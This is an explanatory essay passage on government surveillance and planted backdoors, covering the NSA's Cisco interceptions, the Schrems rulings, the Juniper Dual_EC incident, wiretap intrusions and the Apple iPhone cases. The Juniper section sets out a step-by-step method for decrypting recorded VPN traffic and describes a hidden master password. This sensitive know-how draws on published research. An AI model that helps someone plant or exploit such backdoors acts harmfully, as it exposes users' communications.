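*How the NSA Tampers with US-Made Internet Routers* (Greenwald, 2014) revealed that the NSA put interception tools into American equipment on its way overseas. An internal newsletter from June 2010 explained the method, according to Engadget's *Latest Snowden leak reveals the NSA intercepted and bugged Cisco routers* (2014). Staff intercepted servers and routers bound for surveillance targets, installed "beacon implants" that would later contact the agency, resealed the boxes and sent them on. A photograph showed them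 working on a box with Cisco's logo. Techdirt's *Cisco Goes Straight To The President To Complain About The NSA* quotes a slide that ranked this among the "most productive operations" of the NSA's hacking unit.

John Chambers, Cisco's chief executive, complained to President Obama. Cisco also began shipping some equipment to fake addresses to hide the buyers from the NSA, as Schneier noted in 2015. The interceptions targeted particular customers, but Cisco did not know whose equipment had been tampered with, so it could not assure the others that theirs was untouched.

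The second operation, MUSCULAR, targeted the private fibre links that Google and Yahoo used to move copies of users' data between data centres in several countries. Google encrypted traffic between a user's browser and the edge of its network, but not on these internal links. The NSA and its British counterpart, GCHQ, tapped the links outside the United States. *NSA Infiltrates Links to Yahoo, Google Data Centers Worldwide, Snowden Documents Say* (Gellman and Soltani, 2013) included an NSA sketch of where the public internet met Google's cloud. Two engineers with close ties to Google swore when they saw it. According to DW's *NSA 'hacked Google, Yahoo data'* (2013), a document from January 2013 gave a total of about 181 million records. Democracy Now!'s *NSA Secretly Breaking Into Google, Yahoo Data Links* (2013) quoted Google's chief legal officer as saying the company was "outraged".

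Google had been telling customers that it gave the government data only when the law required it, which was still true but no longer reassured them much.

### The forecasts of lost business

In the best-known forecast, published two months after the first leaks, Castro (2013) expected American cloud providers to lose between $21.5 billion and $35 billion from 2014 to 2016. Castro wrote the paper, *How Much Will PRISM Cost the U.S. Cloud Computing Industry?*, for the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a Washington think tank. His higher figure assumed that American providers would hold 55% of the cloud market outside the United States in 2016 instead of 75%. He expected that market to be worth $113.9 billion, so the 20-point difference meant a loss of $22.8 billion that year.

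Castro conceded that the data behind those assumptions were thin. He relied mainly on a survey in which 10% of respondents outside the United States had cancelled a project with an American cloud provider and 56% said they would be less likely to use one. Respondents who cancelled one project may have kept other business with American providers, and people surveyed a few weeks after a scandal broke may exaggerate what they will do.

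*The Cost of PRISM Will Be Larger Than ITIF Projects*, from the market research company Forrester, estimated a much larger loss of $180 billion. Forrester included outsourcing and hosting, and assumed that customers would also leave providers in other countries whose governments spied. More than half of the loss would have fallen on companies outside the United States. The article called this picture "probably unrealistic", but people often omitted that qualification when they quoted the number.

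In June 2015 one new estimate raised the expected losses and another lowered them. ITIF said losses would "likely far exceed" $35 billion, according to Fortune (2015), but gave no new total. Forrester surveyed customers, and *Government Spying Will Cost US Vendors Fewer Billions Than Initial Estimates* (Ferrara, 2015) put the three-year loss at $47 billion, nearly all of it for traditional outsourcing companies. Cloud services accounted for just over $500 million, about 2% of Castro's lower forecast.

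### Why customers stayed

American cloud companies went on to win more of the European market. European providers' share fell from 29% in 2017 to 15% in 2022 and then levelled off, according to Synergy Research Group's *European Cloud Providers’ Local Market Share Now Holds Steady at 15%* (2025). Amazon, Microsoft and Google held 70%. European providers more than tripled their revenue between 2017 and 2024, but the market grew sixfold. *Cloud Market Share Q2 2026* (Haranas, 2026) reports that the same three companies took 67% of the $143 billion that businesses worldwide spent on cloud infrastructure in one quarter of 2026.

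These figures cannot show how much more American providers would have sold without the Snowden disclosures, and the European data begin four years after the leaks. But if many customers had left American providers, European providers' share should have grown, and instead it fell by half.

Foreign customers more often increased their encryption than left American providers. Forrester's *PRISM's Business Impact* reported that less than a third of companies outside the United States had moved data away from American partners, while more than 90% said the Snowden leak had increased their use of encryption. Moving was more expensive than encrypting, and European providers rarely matched the range of services that Amazon or Microsoft offered. Moving also did not guarantee privacy. Castro noted that German intelligence could monitor telecommunications without a court order.

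### Fighter jets, ministries and routers

Some buyers did leave, and the three best-known cases involved governments.

In September 2013, Snowden's documents showed that the NSA had spied on Brazil's president, Dilma Rousseff, and its state oil company, Petrobras. Rousseff called off a state visit to Washington. That December, Brazil chose 36 Gripen fighters from Sweden's Saab over Boeing's F/A-18, in a contract worth about $4.5 billion. An unnamed Brazilian official told Reuters that the NSA affair had ruined Boeing's chances. Officially, Brazil cited Saab's lower price and willingness to share technology, either of which could have decided the contest. The spying probably made an already close contest harder for Boeing to win.

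Germany's decision is the clearest of the three. In June 2014 the interior ministry said it would let Verizon's contract to supply government networks run out and give the work to Deutsche Telekom. It cited the ties the leaks had exposed between foreign intelligence agencies and companies. The ministry was also reorganising its networks for other reasons, and the contract was tiny by Verizon's standards.

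Cisco's orders in China fell by 18% in the quarter that ended in October 2013. They also fell by 18% in India, 25% in Brazil and 30% in Russia, so weak demand in emerging markets must explain much of the drop. Cisco's executives called the leaks a factor in China but not the main one. Weak demand is a less likely explanation for Cisco's removal from the Chinese central government's approved purchasing list. Reuters reported in 2015 that the list had included 60 Cisco products in 2012 and none by late 2014. Beijing already wanted to favour Chinese manufacturers, but the leaks gave it a good public reason to do so.

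### Encryption, and who holds the keys

The companies' engineers did more to counter the taps than their lobbyists could. Google sped up a project to encrypt the links between its data centres, and Yahoo and Microsoft promised similar measures within weeks of the Post's report. Websites followed, and encrypted connections, which were the exception in 2013, are now normal. Encryption made a tap on Google's cables far less useful, though an agency could still serve an order on Google.

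Technology companies also sued for permission to publish more about secret orders. Under a January 2014 settlement, they can publish the number of national-security requests they receive, but only in broad ranges and after a delay. Customers can learn from these transparency reports roughly how many accounts are affected, but not whose accounts or what the government took.

Some designs left companies with nothing useful to hand over. From September 2014, Apple encrypted iPhones so that it could not unlock them for the police, and by April 2016 WhatsApp had end-to-end encryption for a billion users. Businesses could encrypt their files before uploading them to the cloud and keep the keys. This works well for storage and backups, but badly when the cloud company has to search the data or run an AI model on it.

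Microsoft went further in Germany, where from 2016 it sold a version of its cloud in which T-Systems, part of Deutsche Telekom, controlled access to customers' data. The service cost more than Microsoft's ordinary cloud and lagged behind it in features, and few customers would pay much for protection from American orders. Microsoft stopped accepting new customers in 2018 and closed the service in 2021.

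### The two Schrems judgments

European courts imposed a penalty that did not depend on what customers were willing to pay. EU law generally forbids companies from sending personal data abroad unless the destination protects it about as well as the EU does. Since 2000, the European Commission had accepted that American companies met this standard if they signed up to the Safe Harbour principles.

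Max Schrems, an Austrian law student, complained in 2013 that Facebook was sending his data to a country where PRISM could collect it. In October 2015 the EU's highest court, the Court of Justice, annulled Safe Harbour, the framework for such transfers. The court held that giving authorities general access to the content of communications violated the essence of the right to privacy, and that Europeans had no legal remedy. In July 2020, in a second case that Schrems had started, the court annulled the replacement, Privacy Shield. It found that surveillance under Section 702 was not limited to what was strictly necessary, and that the official responsible for handling complaints could not bind the intelligence agencies.

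Companies kept sending data to the United States after both judgments by switching to standard contracts that promised to protect it. The second judgment required them to check whether American law let them keep that promise. In May 2023 Ireland's regulator decided that Facebook's owner, Meta, could not keep it, fined the company €1.2 billion and ordered it to stop the transfers. A new transatlantic agreement, the Data Privacy Framework, took effect that July, before Meta had to comply.

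The framework rests on the October 2022 executive order that limits surveillance of foreigners and on a Data Protection Review Court that hears their complaints. noyb's *US Supreme Court just blew up EU-US Data Transfers* objects that this "court" is part of the Justice Department. noyb, a privacy group founded by Schrems, is a party to the dispute, but the objection is correct.

In September 2025 the EU's General Court, the tier below the Court of Justice, upheld the framework against a challenge by the French member of parliament Philippe Latombe (Wery, 2025, *Transfert de données personnelles vers les États-Unis*). The court judged the agreement by the circumstances of 2023, and Latombe has appealed. On 29 June 2026 the US Supreme Court ruled in *Trump v. Slaughter* that the president could dismiss members of the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces companies' promises under the framework.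 *EU, US officials unmoved by litigation potentially impacting Data Privacy Framework* (Duball, 2026) quotes a European Commission official who said the ruling mainly concerned commercial matters and not government access to data. That is right about the Federal Trade Commission, but if the president controls every executive body, the review court's independence looks weaker too. Schrems was preparing a new case in August.

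The framework remains in force for now, and more than 3,700 organisations use it. Section 702 has lapsed, but the European objection remains because collection continues.

### From spying to cutting off

Since 2025 Europeans have worried as much about losing American services as about surveillance through them. In May 2025 the Associated Press reported that the chief prosecutor of the International Criminal Court, Karim Khan, had lost his Microsoft email account after the United States imposed sanctions on him. Microsoft said it had never stopped serving the court itself. The court later decided to replace Microsoft's office software with a German product. The worry extends beyond Europe and beyond American sanctions. In July 2025 Microsoft suspended services to Nayara, an Indian oil refiner partly owned by Russia's Rosneft, because of EU sanctions, and restored them only after Nayara went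 to court.

Encryption does not protect customers from being cut off from a service. A customer who holds the keys still cannot use data on a server that has been switched off, so one who fears a cut-off needs another supplier or a copy of their own.

In June 2026, a US government order raised the same fear about AI by leading Anthropic to switch off Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5. It was the first known American use of export controls against a particular frontier model, according to Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026), and it covered even Anthropic's own foreign staff. Anthropic's other models stayed available. Access to Fable returned about two weeks later, according to Fortune (2026), after the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, said the government had worked with the company to ensure the model's "alignment" with American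 interests. That wording was unlikely to reassure foreign customers.

According to Reiners, European officials then asked Washington to guarantee future access to advanced chips and models but did not get even an informal promise. Brussels has tightened its rules for American cloud providers, according to Euronews' *Brussels tightens rules on US cloud providers in tech sovereignty push* (2026). Its plans for digital sovereignty, meaning control over the technology Europe depends on, will take years. GMF's *Europe Tackles Tech Sovereignty* predicts that President Trump will have left office before many of the provisions take effect.

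In a YouGov poll described by Scott (2026) in *Almost Two-Thirds of Europeans Back Replacing US Tech, Poll Finds*, just over 60% of people in five large EU countries favoured replacing American services, but 41% thought this unrealistic and 40% realistic. In November 2026 Le Monde Informatique's *Cloud souverain* (2026) found more European organisations turning to local cloud providers, though the three big American providers were still far ahead. *US-Infrastruktur boomt* (2026) warns that the American AI boom could be hiding a shift, because many storage suppliers publish no reliable figures for Europe.

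### Attitudes to American and Chinese AI

In a poll of Europeans for Politico, reported by TechCentral.ie, 84% of respondents did not trust American technology companies with personal data and 93% did not trust Chinese ones. The gap is smaller than the American debate about Chinese models would suggest, but the poll asked about personal data, which is a poor measure of fear of sabotage.

Governments have distinguished more sharply than the public between Chinese and American AI. Australia and Taiwan banned DeepSeek from government devices in early 2025, and the Czech Republic barred its products from the state administration that July. Governments have treated American services more mildly, usually restricting them on other grounds. Italy's regulator blocked ChatGPT for about a month in 2023 over data protection. But India's finance ministry told its staff in January 2025 to keep both ChatGPT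 and DeepSeek off office computers.

The fear of a cut-off favours Chinese open-weight models, because neither Washington nor Beijing can switch off a downloaded copy. Reiners thinks Europeans may find these models "irresistible" because they are much cheaper to run and offer an alternative to American suppliers.

### Whether the losses were large enough to deter

Distrust after 2013 changed how people used American technology far more than whether they bought it. Most customers stayed, but companies encrypted their data and some governments moved sensitive contracts elsewhere.

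Even the forecast losses might not have deterred Washington. Hacking Distributed's *Cost of Surveilling the Cloud* (2013) averaged ITIF's higher figure to about $12 billion a year, and guessed that the NSA spent a similar amount on broad surveillance. Forrester's later estimate of cloud losses comes to about $170 million a year, less than the $250 million a year the NSA was spending on its project to weaken commercial encryption. Forrester's total of $47 billion is much more serious, if its survey was right. But outsourcing companies bore most of that loss, and none of it came out of the NSA's budget.

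Congress renewed Section 702 in 2018 and again, in a broader form, in 2024. It lapsed in 2026 over a dispute that was not about exports. Foreign pressure had more effect when it threatened the legal basis for transatlantic data transfers, since President Biden issued the 2022 executive order largely to satisfy the EU's Court of Justice. It is not publicly known whether the NSA still opens parcels.

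## Juniper firewalls and other planted access that rivals took over, 2004 to 2024

A hidden weakness can also harm the country that planted it if a rival learns to use it. The best-documented example became public on 17 December 2015, when Juniper Networks, a Californian maker of network equipment, announced that it had found "unauthorized code" in its NetScreen firewalls. In *Important Announcement about ScreenOS*, Juniper's chief information officer, Worrall (2015), told customers that the code could let an attacker take control of the devices and decrypt VPN connections. A VPN, or virtual private network, encrypts traffic so that it can cross the public internet safely, for example between two offices of the same company. Worrall said Juniper had received no reports of anyone exploiting the flaws.

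NetScreen's customers included major banks, nine of the ten largest telecommunications companies and the US Defense Department, according to Bloomberg's *Juniper Breach Mystery Starts to Clear With New Details on Hackers* (2021). An eavesdropper could therefore have reached American secrets as well as foreign ones.

Juniper did not say what the code did. Outside researchers compared the faulty software with the repaired version and found that the VPN repair changed only a few constants. One was Q, a point used by Dual_EC. Whoever creates Q can keep a secret number, d, that makes the generator predictable. Checkoway, Cohney and colleagues published the fullest reconstruction in *A Systematic Analysis of the Juniper Dual EC Incident* and later condensed it into *Where Did I Leave My Keys?* They had no access to Juniper's source code or records, so they reverse-engineered dozens of released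 versions of ScreenOS, the firewalls' operating system.

### What Juniper changed in 2008

Juniper added Dual_EC and made several other changes in ScreenOS 6.2, released in October 2008. Until then, the firewalls had used an ordinary generator called X9.31. The new version kept X9.31 but used Dual_EC to supply its starting values.

| | ScreenOS 6.1 | ScreenOS 6.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Intended source of random numbers | X9.31 | X9.31, started by Dual_EC |
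| How often X9.31 got new starting values | Every 10,000 calls | Every call |
| Did X9.31 run? | Yes | No, because of a bug |
| Length of the random number sent unencrypted | 20 bytes | 32 bytes |
| Were those numbers made in advance? | No | Yes |

The design was safe on paper because an eavesdropper needs Dual_EC's raw output to exploit it, and X9.31 should have scrambled that output before it left the device.

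The bug was in a counter. X9.31 produced its output eight bytes at a time, and the program used the counter to stop at 32 bytes. But the routine that fetched new starting values from Dual_EC used the same counter and left it at 32, so the program skipped X9.31. Both routines also stored their results in the same piece of memory, so the program returned the raw Dual_EC output that was still there. Under the default settings, this happened on every call.

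The mistake is hard to see. Several experienced researchers who suspected a bug in that routine missed it before another researcher, Willem Pinckaers, spotted it. The laboratory that certified ScreenOS for government use also did not notice that X9.31 never ran.

The longer random number mattered just as much. At the start of a VPN connection, each side sends the other an unencrypted random number called a nonce. An eavesdropper needs about 26 bytes of raw Dual_EC output to work out the generator's state, so the old 20-byte nonces would have made the attack impractical. Checkoway and colleagues knew of no cryptographic benefit from nonces longer than 20 bytes.

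Generating nonces in advance also helped eavesdroppers. Someone who recovers the generator's state can predict later numbers but not earlier ones, so the attack works on a connection only if its nonce was generated before its secret key. ScreenOS 6.2 kept a queue of nonces and filled it before generating keys. After a restart, it might use the generator's first four numbers as nonces and the fifth and sixth as keys. The first connection would then use number 1 as its nonce and number 5 as its key, so anyone who saw number 1 could calculate number 5. Without the queue, an eavesdropper would have had to use the nonce from one connection to attack a later one.

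As far as outsiders can tell, Juniper's own engineers made all these changes. The researchers attribute them to a mix of deliberate decisions, accidents and oversights. So many changes helpful to an attacker in one release look suspicious, but each also has an innocent explanation. For example, Dual_EC took about 125 times as long as X9.31 in the researchers' test, which would be a good reason to generate numbers in advance.

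Juniper also used its own Q instead of the NSA's. Even if the NSA had kept the d for its own Q, it could not have used that number to read traffic from these firewalls, which required the d for Juniper's Q. Nobody outside the company knows how Juniper generated its Q. As Cryptography Engineering pointed out, Juniper could have shown that nobody held the matching d by deriving Q from a hash of an English phrase, but there is no evidence that it did.

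### The new Q of 2012

By August 2012 an intruder had broken into Juniper's systems and replaced Q in the source code. The intruder also had to update a self-test that compared the generator's output with a stored answer, because the test would otherwise have failed. These seem to have been the only changes to the encryption. Juniper then sent the altered software to customers in official releases for more than three years.

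In October 2013, after the Snowden disclosures had discredited Dual_EC, Juniper published a note saying its customers were safe because ScreenOS used Juniper's own Q and processed the output with X9.31. Both claims were false by then, since the firewalls were shipping with the intruder's Q and X9.31 had not run by default since 2008.

Anyone who knew the d for the new Q could decrypt a VPN connection just by recording it:

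1. The eavesdropper takes the firewall's 32-byte nonce. The first 30 bytes are most of one Dual_EC output, with two bytes missing, and the last two belong to the next output.
2. They guess the missing bytes and use d to find the generator's next state, as in the attacks on web connections, then check the candidates against the last two bytes. Usually between one and three survive.
3. They run the generator forward to find the firewall's private key for this connection. The firewall has also sent a public value calculated from that key, so they can check whether they have the right one.
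4. They combine the private key with the public value from the other side, which gives them the secret that the two sides share.
5. That secret unlocks a further exchange of keys, which protects the traffic itself. They repeat the calculation there and read everything that follows.

The researchers tested this on the firewall they had bought, using a Q for which they knew d. They set up three kinds of VPN connection, two using the older version of the key-exchange protocol and one using its successor, and decrypted each using only the recorded data from that connection.

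A customer's protection would have depended on its protocol and password. The older protocol could mix a password shared by both sides into the encryption keys, so an eavesdropper also had to guess the password. The researchers used a password they already knew. A strong password would have defeated the attack, but many companies choose weak ones. The newer protocol uses the password only to check identities, so it gave no such protection.

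The experiment shows what the intruder could have done if they knew the d for their own Q. They probably did, since there is little other reason to replace Q. Nobody has shown that the intruder decrypted any particular message. Juniper warned in 2015 that there was no way to detect this kind of eavesdropping, because a listener never has to touch the firewall.

### The master password

The other, much cruder flaw was a password that someone had added to ScreenOS. Anyone who entered it, with any username, gained full control of the device. Rapid7's *CVE-2015-7755* (2015) explains that the password looked like one of the many fragments of debugging text in the program, presumably so that a reviewer would overlook it. An employee of the Dutch security company Fox-IT said the firm had found it within six hours. About 26,000 NetScreen devices were accepting remote logins from the internet at the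 time.

It is unclear when the password was added. *Where Did I Leave My Keys?* dates the first affected release to April 2013, while Rapid7 dates it to late 2013. Using the password left an entry in the device's log, though an intruder with full control could delete that entry.

Once the password was public, anybody could use it. According to NIST's *CVE-2015-7755*, the US government did not add the flaw to its catalogue of vulnerabilities that attackers are known to exploit until 2 October 2025, almost ten years after Juniper had fixed it. Researchers also published the new Q within days, but that did not let anyone else decrypt anything, because they still did not have d.

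Juniper's repair put the old Q back and left the counter bug in place. If anyone had known the d for the original Q, the update would have restored their access. In January 2016, after press coverage of the researchers' findings, Juniper promised to remove Dual_EC later that year. SecurityWeek quoted Worrall as saying he still believed the existing code was good enough until then.

### Who asked for Dual_EC, and who changed it

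Readers can check everything up to this point against software that Juniper released. The only evidence about motives comes from a few carefully worded statements by the company and from unnamed sources.

In June 2020 sixteen members of Congress asked Juniper how Dual_EC, an algorithm designed by the NSA, had ended up in its products (Office of Sen. Ron Wyden, *Wyden, Lee, Booker and 13 House Members Question Juniper Networks Over Secret*). Juniper replied that it believed a "sophisticated nation-state hacking unit" was responsible for the intrusion, but did not name the country (Juniper Networks, 2020). Its general counsel, Brian Martin, wrote that Dual_EC had "neither caused nor aided" the intrusion. Matthew Green, one of the researchers, told CyberScoop that this was technically true, since the hackers did not use Dual_EC to break in (*After SolarWinds breach, lawmakers ask NSA for help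 in cracking Juniper cold*). But once inside, they altered it to spy on Juniper's customers.

Juniper has also confirmed that it added Dual_EC "at the request of a customer", according to *Lynch Joins Letter Questioning NSA Response Following Supply Chain Hacks*, from the Office of Rep. Stephen Lynch. The company refused to name the customer or say whether it was a US government agency.

Bloomberg reported that the Pentagon had made Dual_EC a condition of some future contracts, citing a former senior intelligence official and three Juniper employees. They also said Juniper's engineers knew that some experts suspected a backdoor. Bloomberg identified the intruders as APT 5, a hacking group linked to the Chinese government, citing two people involved in Juniper's investigation and an internal document. According to these sources, Juniper had noticed breaches in 2012 and 2014 but took them for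 ordinary theft of trade secrets. *Spy Agency Ducks Questions About ‘Back Doors’ in Tech Products* (2020), an earlier Reuters story republished by Claims Journal, also reported that investigators blamed China. China's foreign ministry rejected accusations made without conclusive evidence, and the Pentagon would not discuss its dealings with Juniper.

The account of Pentagon pressure is believable because four people told much the same story and it fits what Juniper admitted about a customer. But even if the Pentagon asked for Dual_EC, nobody has publicly connected it with the choice of Q, the longer nonce or the bug. If Juniper added the generator to please a federal buyer, it is also a little odd that the company never sought federal certification for its version of Dual_EC.

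The case against China is somewhat weaker, because neither news organisation published technical evidence that outsiders could examine. Bloomberg's dates are also slightly off. Its sources said the master password was added in 2014, but a 2013 release already contained it.

Congress learned less from the NSA than from Juniper. In 2018 NSA officials told Wyden's staff that a "lessons learned" report existed, but the agency later said it could not find the report. In January 2021 a group of lawmakers asked whether the NSA had known that Dual_EC contained a backdoor, and whether it had asked Juniper to use the algorithm or to use different values for P and Q. Later that year, Wyden said the agency had refused to answer his questions.

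So the Chinese intruders may have taken over a working American backdoor, or nobody may ever have held the secret value d for Juniper's Q. In the second case, the NSA would have designed the mechanism, but the intruders would have been the first to make it work in these firewalls. Reuters reported that Juniper had told Congress a foreign government "converted" a mechanism the NSA created, but that claim is not in Martin's published letter.

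### Wiretap systems in Greece and the United States

Phone companies must be able to tap calls when a court or ministry orders it, so most exchanges come with equipment to do it. Unlike Dual_EC, this equipment is not secret, but it still gives intruders a ready-made way to listen to calls.

In March 2005 the Greek prime minister, Costas Karamanlis, learned that someone was tapping his mobile phone. The other targets included the mayor of Athens and at least 100 other senior figures, according to an investigation by the engineers Prevelakis and Spinellis quoted in *Story of the Greek Wiretapping Scandal* (Schneier, 2007). All the targets were Vodafone Greece customers, and the tapping had begun around the time of the 2004 Athens Olympics.

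Vodafone's exchanges came from the Swedish company Ericsson, which had preinstalled parts of a wiretapping feature. To use it, an operator had to pay millions of dollars for further hardware, software and passwords. *Greek Wiretapping Scandal* (Schneier, 2006) quotes a Wall Street Journal report in which both companies said Vodafone had not bought these. The intruders switched the feature on anyway, with 6,500 lines of code in a specialist language that few programmers know. *A Phone Exchange Rootkit* (Spinellis) describes this code as a rootkit, software that hides its own presence. Because Vodafone lacked the complete system for managing taps, its staff had no ordinary way to see that any were running.

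The operation was discovered after Vodafone asked Ericsson to find out why some text messages had failed to arrive. Vodafone immediately removed the rogue software, which ended any chance of watching the intruders at work. The company also erased important logs. Greek regulators fined Vodafone €76 million, according to The Register (2007).

The suspected intruder in this case was the United States, an ally of Greece. In February 2015 Greek authorities issued an arrest warrant for a CIA official who had been based in Athens, and The Intercept (2015) reported that the NSA had also taken part. A Greek prosecutor later proposed putting the official on trial, according to Statewatch's *GREECE*. These are accusations and press reports, not trial findings. One of the tapped phones belonged to a US embassy employee, which slightly weakens the case for US involvement but does not rule it out.

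Two decades later, the United States was the victim. In October 2024 the Wall Street Journal reported that a Chinese group called Salt Typhoon had entered the networks of several American carriers, including AT&T and Verizon, and might have reached the systems that a 1994 law requires carriers to have for court-ordered wiretaps. In November the FBI and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency confirmed that hackers linked to China had stolen customers' call records and intercepted the communications of a small number of people, mostly in government or politics. The hackers had also copied some of the information that carriers were collecting for law enforcement under court orders. By the end of the year the White House had counted nine affected carriers.

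American and allied agencies said in August 2025 that the Chinese group Salt Typhoon had mostly exploited known flaws in routers and other network equipment, which the carriers could have fixed. The public evidence does not support the claim, sometimes made, that the wiretap law let the group in. A carrier with no wiretap system would still have lost its call records. But the system gave the intruders information about whom the American authorities were watching, which they could not easily have found elsewhere. A foreign intelligence service could use that to learn which of its agents were in danger.

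In December 2024 American officials advised people at high risk to use end-to-end encrypted messaging. For much of the previous decade, the FBI had complained that this encryption kept it from reading suspects' messages.

### EternalBlue, a flaw the NSA kept

EternalBlue, a tool often listed alongside the Juniper case, exploited a mistake Microsoft had made in Windows file-sharing software, not a planted backdoor. The NSA found the mistake and, according to the Washington Post, used it for more than five years without telling Microsoft.

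The agency warned Microsoft only after it had lost control of EternalBlue. Microsoft released a patch in March 2017, and in April a group called the Shadow Brokers published the tool online. In May the WannaCry attack, which the United States attributed to North Korea, used it to spread to more than 200,000 computers in about 150 countries and disrupted hospitals across England. In June Russian military hackers used it in the NotPetya attack, which the White House estimated caused $10 billion in damage.

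A rival may be able to obtain an agency's hacking tools without a leak. In 2019 Symantec reported that a Chinese group had been using versions of some NSA tools since March 2016, a year before the Shadow Brokers published them. Symantec thought the group might have reconstructed them after observing an NSA attack.

The NSA left Microsoft's customers exposed for longer to a Windows flaw that the agency had not created. The case therefore counts against the NSA's judgment that it could keep a discovery to itself, but it provides little evidence about planting a backdoor whose key is a secret number.

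### Where "nobody but us" failed

The case for such a backdoor is better than its critics often allow. Green's *From Heartbleed to Juniper and Beyond* traces the idea to work that the cryptographers Adam Young and Moti Yung published in 1996. The product contains only the lock, Q, and the agency keeps the key, d. A rival can steal the source code, take the device apart and hire every engineer who worked on it, and still not have the key. The Greek wiretaps, Juniper's master password and EternalBlue had no such protection. Anyone with a copy of EternalBlue, for example, could use it.

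As far as anyone knows, no one has solved the mathematical problem that keeps d secret. The intruders replaced Juniper's Q, which suggests that they could not find its d, since knowing it would have let them eavesdrop without changing anything.

Instead of calculating d for the existing Q, the intruders edited the program to use a new Q and kept the new d. The difficulty of calculating d doesn't protect against someone who can make that change. From then on, only the intruders could use the backdoor. If an American agency had been using the old one, it would have lost access to every firewall that installed the update.

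A defender of NOBUS could rightly reply that people with access to Juniper's source code could have planted something else, as the master password shows. But the password was new code, and investigators found it within hours once they knew to look. *Where Did I Leave My Keys?* argues that anyone adding a hidden decryption mechanism from scratch must usually make extensive changes, which a colleague might notice. At Juniper the mechanism was already there, so the intruders only had to replace a few constants with others that looked just as random.

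Code signing would not have helped either, because the intruders altered the source code before Juniper released it. To keep a backdoor exclusive, an agency has to protect its own secret number and also rely on the security of every company whose products contain the backdoor, even though those companies may not know they have anything to protect.

The NSA seems to have accepted part of this. Three former senior intelligence officials told Reuters that the agency must now, before it seeks a backdoor, weigh the possible fallout and arrange for some kind of warning in case an adversary finds and manipulates it. Wyden's aides said the NSA would not give them even the gist of the new rules.

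## How far American law can force a company to change its software, 2013 to 2026

Juniper says it added Dual_EC because a customer asked. It is much less clear whether the US government could have ordered it to do so. Several laws oblige companies to help investigators, but Congress wrote most of them for telephone lines. Courts have rarely decided whether these laws allow the government to force a company to alter its product. In both of the best-known iPhone cases, the government dropped its demand before a higher court could rule.

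### Wiretap readiness and technical assistance

The Communications Assistance for Law Enforcement Act of 1994, or CALEA, is the nearest thing in American law to a general duty to build in access. It requires telephone companies to design networks that let them isolate a customer's calls and deliver them to the police under a court order. In 2005 the Federal Communications Commission extended the duty to broadband providers and to internet phone services that connect with the ordinary telephone network.

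Under the Act, police and intelligence agencies can't dictate a particular design or veto a new feature. A carrier doesn't have to decrypt a customer's messages unless it supplied the encryption and holds the key. The duty excludes "information services", which the Act defines as offering a capability for generating, storing or processing information over telecommunications. Email is exempt, and a chatbot almost certainly is too. From about 2010 the FBI wanted Congress to extend the law to internet companies, but Congress never did.

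Other surveillance laws apply only once the government has authority for a particular wiretap. The company must then provide whatever "technical assistance" the wiretap needs, with as little interference to its service as possible. Section 702 directives impose a similar duty. None of these laws specifies whether assistance includes writing new software.

The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, considered a similar question in 2003. The FBI wanted to listen to suspects through the emergency-call system in their car. The company could open a line from the car's microphone, but the driver could not use the emergency service while the FBI was listening. The court held that the law covered the company, but that disabling the service was too much interference. Under that reasoning, a well-hidden change would be easier to justify than a noticeable one, because a customer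 who notices no difference has suffered little interference.

In 2018 the Justice Department tried to make Facebook help it listen to encrypted Messenger calls between suspected gang members. According to Reuters, Facebook said it could comply only by rewriting code that all its users relied on or by hacking the suspect. The judge reportedly refused to hold Facebook in contempt, but the ruling remains sealed, so other companies cannot rely on its reasoning.

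### Lavabit's master key

Lavabit was a small encrypted email service in Texas with about 400,000 users, including Edward Snowden. In June 2013 the FBI obtained an order to record the addressing information on one user's messages. The owner, Ladar Levison, eventually offered to write code to collect it, for up to $3,500. Prosecutors wanted the data in real time and did not trust him to collect it. They obtained a warrant for the private key that encrypted the connections between Lavabit and its customers.

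The same key protected every customer's traffic, so anyone who held it and could intercept the traffic could read all of it. Prosecutors said their equipment would discard everything except the suspect's data. Levison first handed over the key as 11 pages of tiny print. The judge fined him $5,000 a day until he supplied a usable copy. He did so two days later and then shut the service down.

In April 2014 a federal appeals court upheld the contempt finding because Levison had not raised his main objections properly in the lower court. The court did not decide whether "technical assistance" can include a master key. Lavabit did not have to change its software, but the order exposed far more people than a directive for one account would have. An order for a developer's code-signing key would likewise put all of that developer's customers at risk.

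### The iPhone orders of 2016

When no specific law fits, prosecutors can turn to the All Writs Act of 1789, which lets federal courts issue orders that are "necessary or appropriate" to support their other powers and consistent with the principles of law. In 1977 the Supreme Court used the Act to make the New York Telephone Company help the FBI record the numbers a suspect dialled. The Court considered how closely the company was connected to the case, how heavy the burden was, and whether the FBI could manage without its help. The company already used such recording devices for its own purposes, so the order did not require it to do anything new.

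On 16 February 2016 Sheri Pym, a magistrate judge in California, relied on the Act to demand much more from Apple. The FBI had an iPhone 5C used by one of the attackers who had killed 14 people in San Bernardino. The phone could erase its data after ten wrong passcodes, and it imposed growing delays between attempts. Pym ordered Apple to write software that removed both protections and let the FBI enter passcodes electronically. The phone took about 80 milliseconds to check each one, so a computer could have tried all 10,000 four-digit codes in about 13 minutes.

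The FBI could not just write and install the software itself, because an iPhone runs an operating system only if Apple has signed it. Flame's makers had forged a Microsoft certificate to get past a similar check, but the FBI wanted a court to make Apple sign the software.

Apple estimated that creating the software would take six to ten people two to four weeks. The government called this a modest burden for so large a company, and said Apple could limit the software to that phone. Apple answered that the main burden would come from later cases. It had good reason to expect them, since the Manhattan district attorney said he had 175 iPhones waiting to be unlocked. Apple also argued that Congress had decided in CALEA not to give the government the power to compel such work.

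On 29 February James Orenstein, a magistrate judge in New York, accepted much of that argument in a drug case. The phone ran an older operating system, and Apple could extract its data without writing new software, as it had done for investigators about 70 times before. Orenstein still refused to order Apple to do so, holding that the All Writs Act did not let a court grant a power that Congress had considered but not adopted.

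The government dropped its demand in the San Bernardino case in March, after an outside contractor unlocked the phone, and in the New York case in April, after somebody gave prosecutors the passcode. The Justice Department's inspector general later found that the FBI had gone to court before checking properly with all its own technical units. One of those units knew of a contractor close to a solution, which weakens the claim that the FBI needed Apple's help.

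Neither decision binds other courts. Orenstein's deserves more weight, because he heard Apple's arguments and explained his reasoning at length, while Pym issued her order before Apple had responded. But a higher court could side with the government, especially if the software change were small and the case were urgent.

### Yahoo's mail scanner

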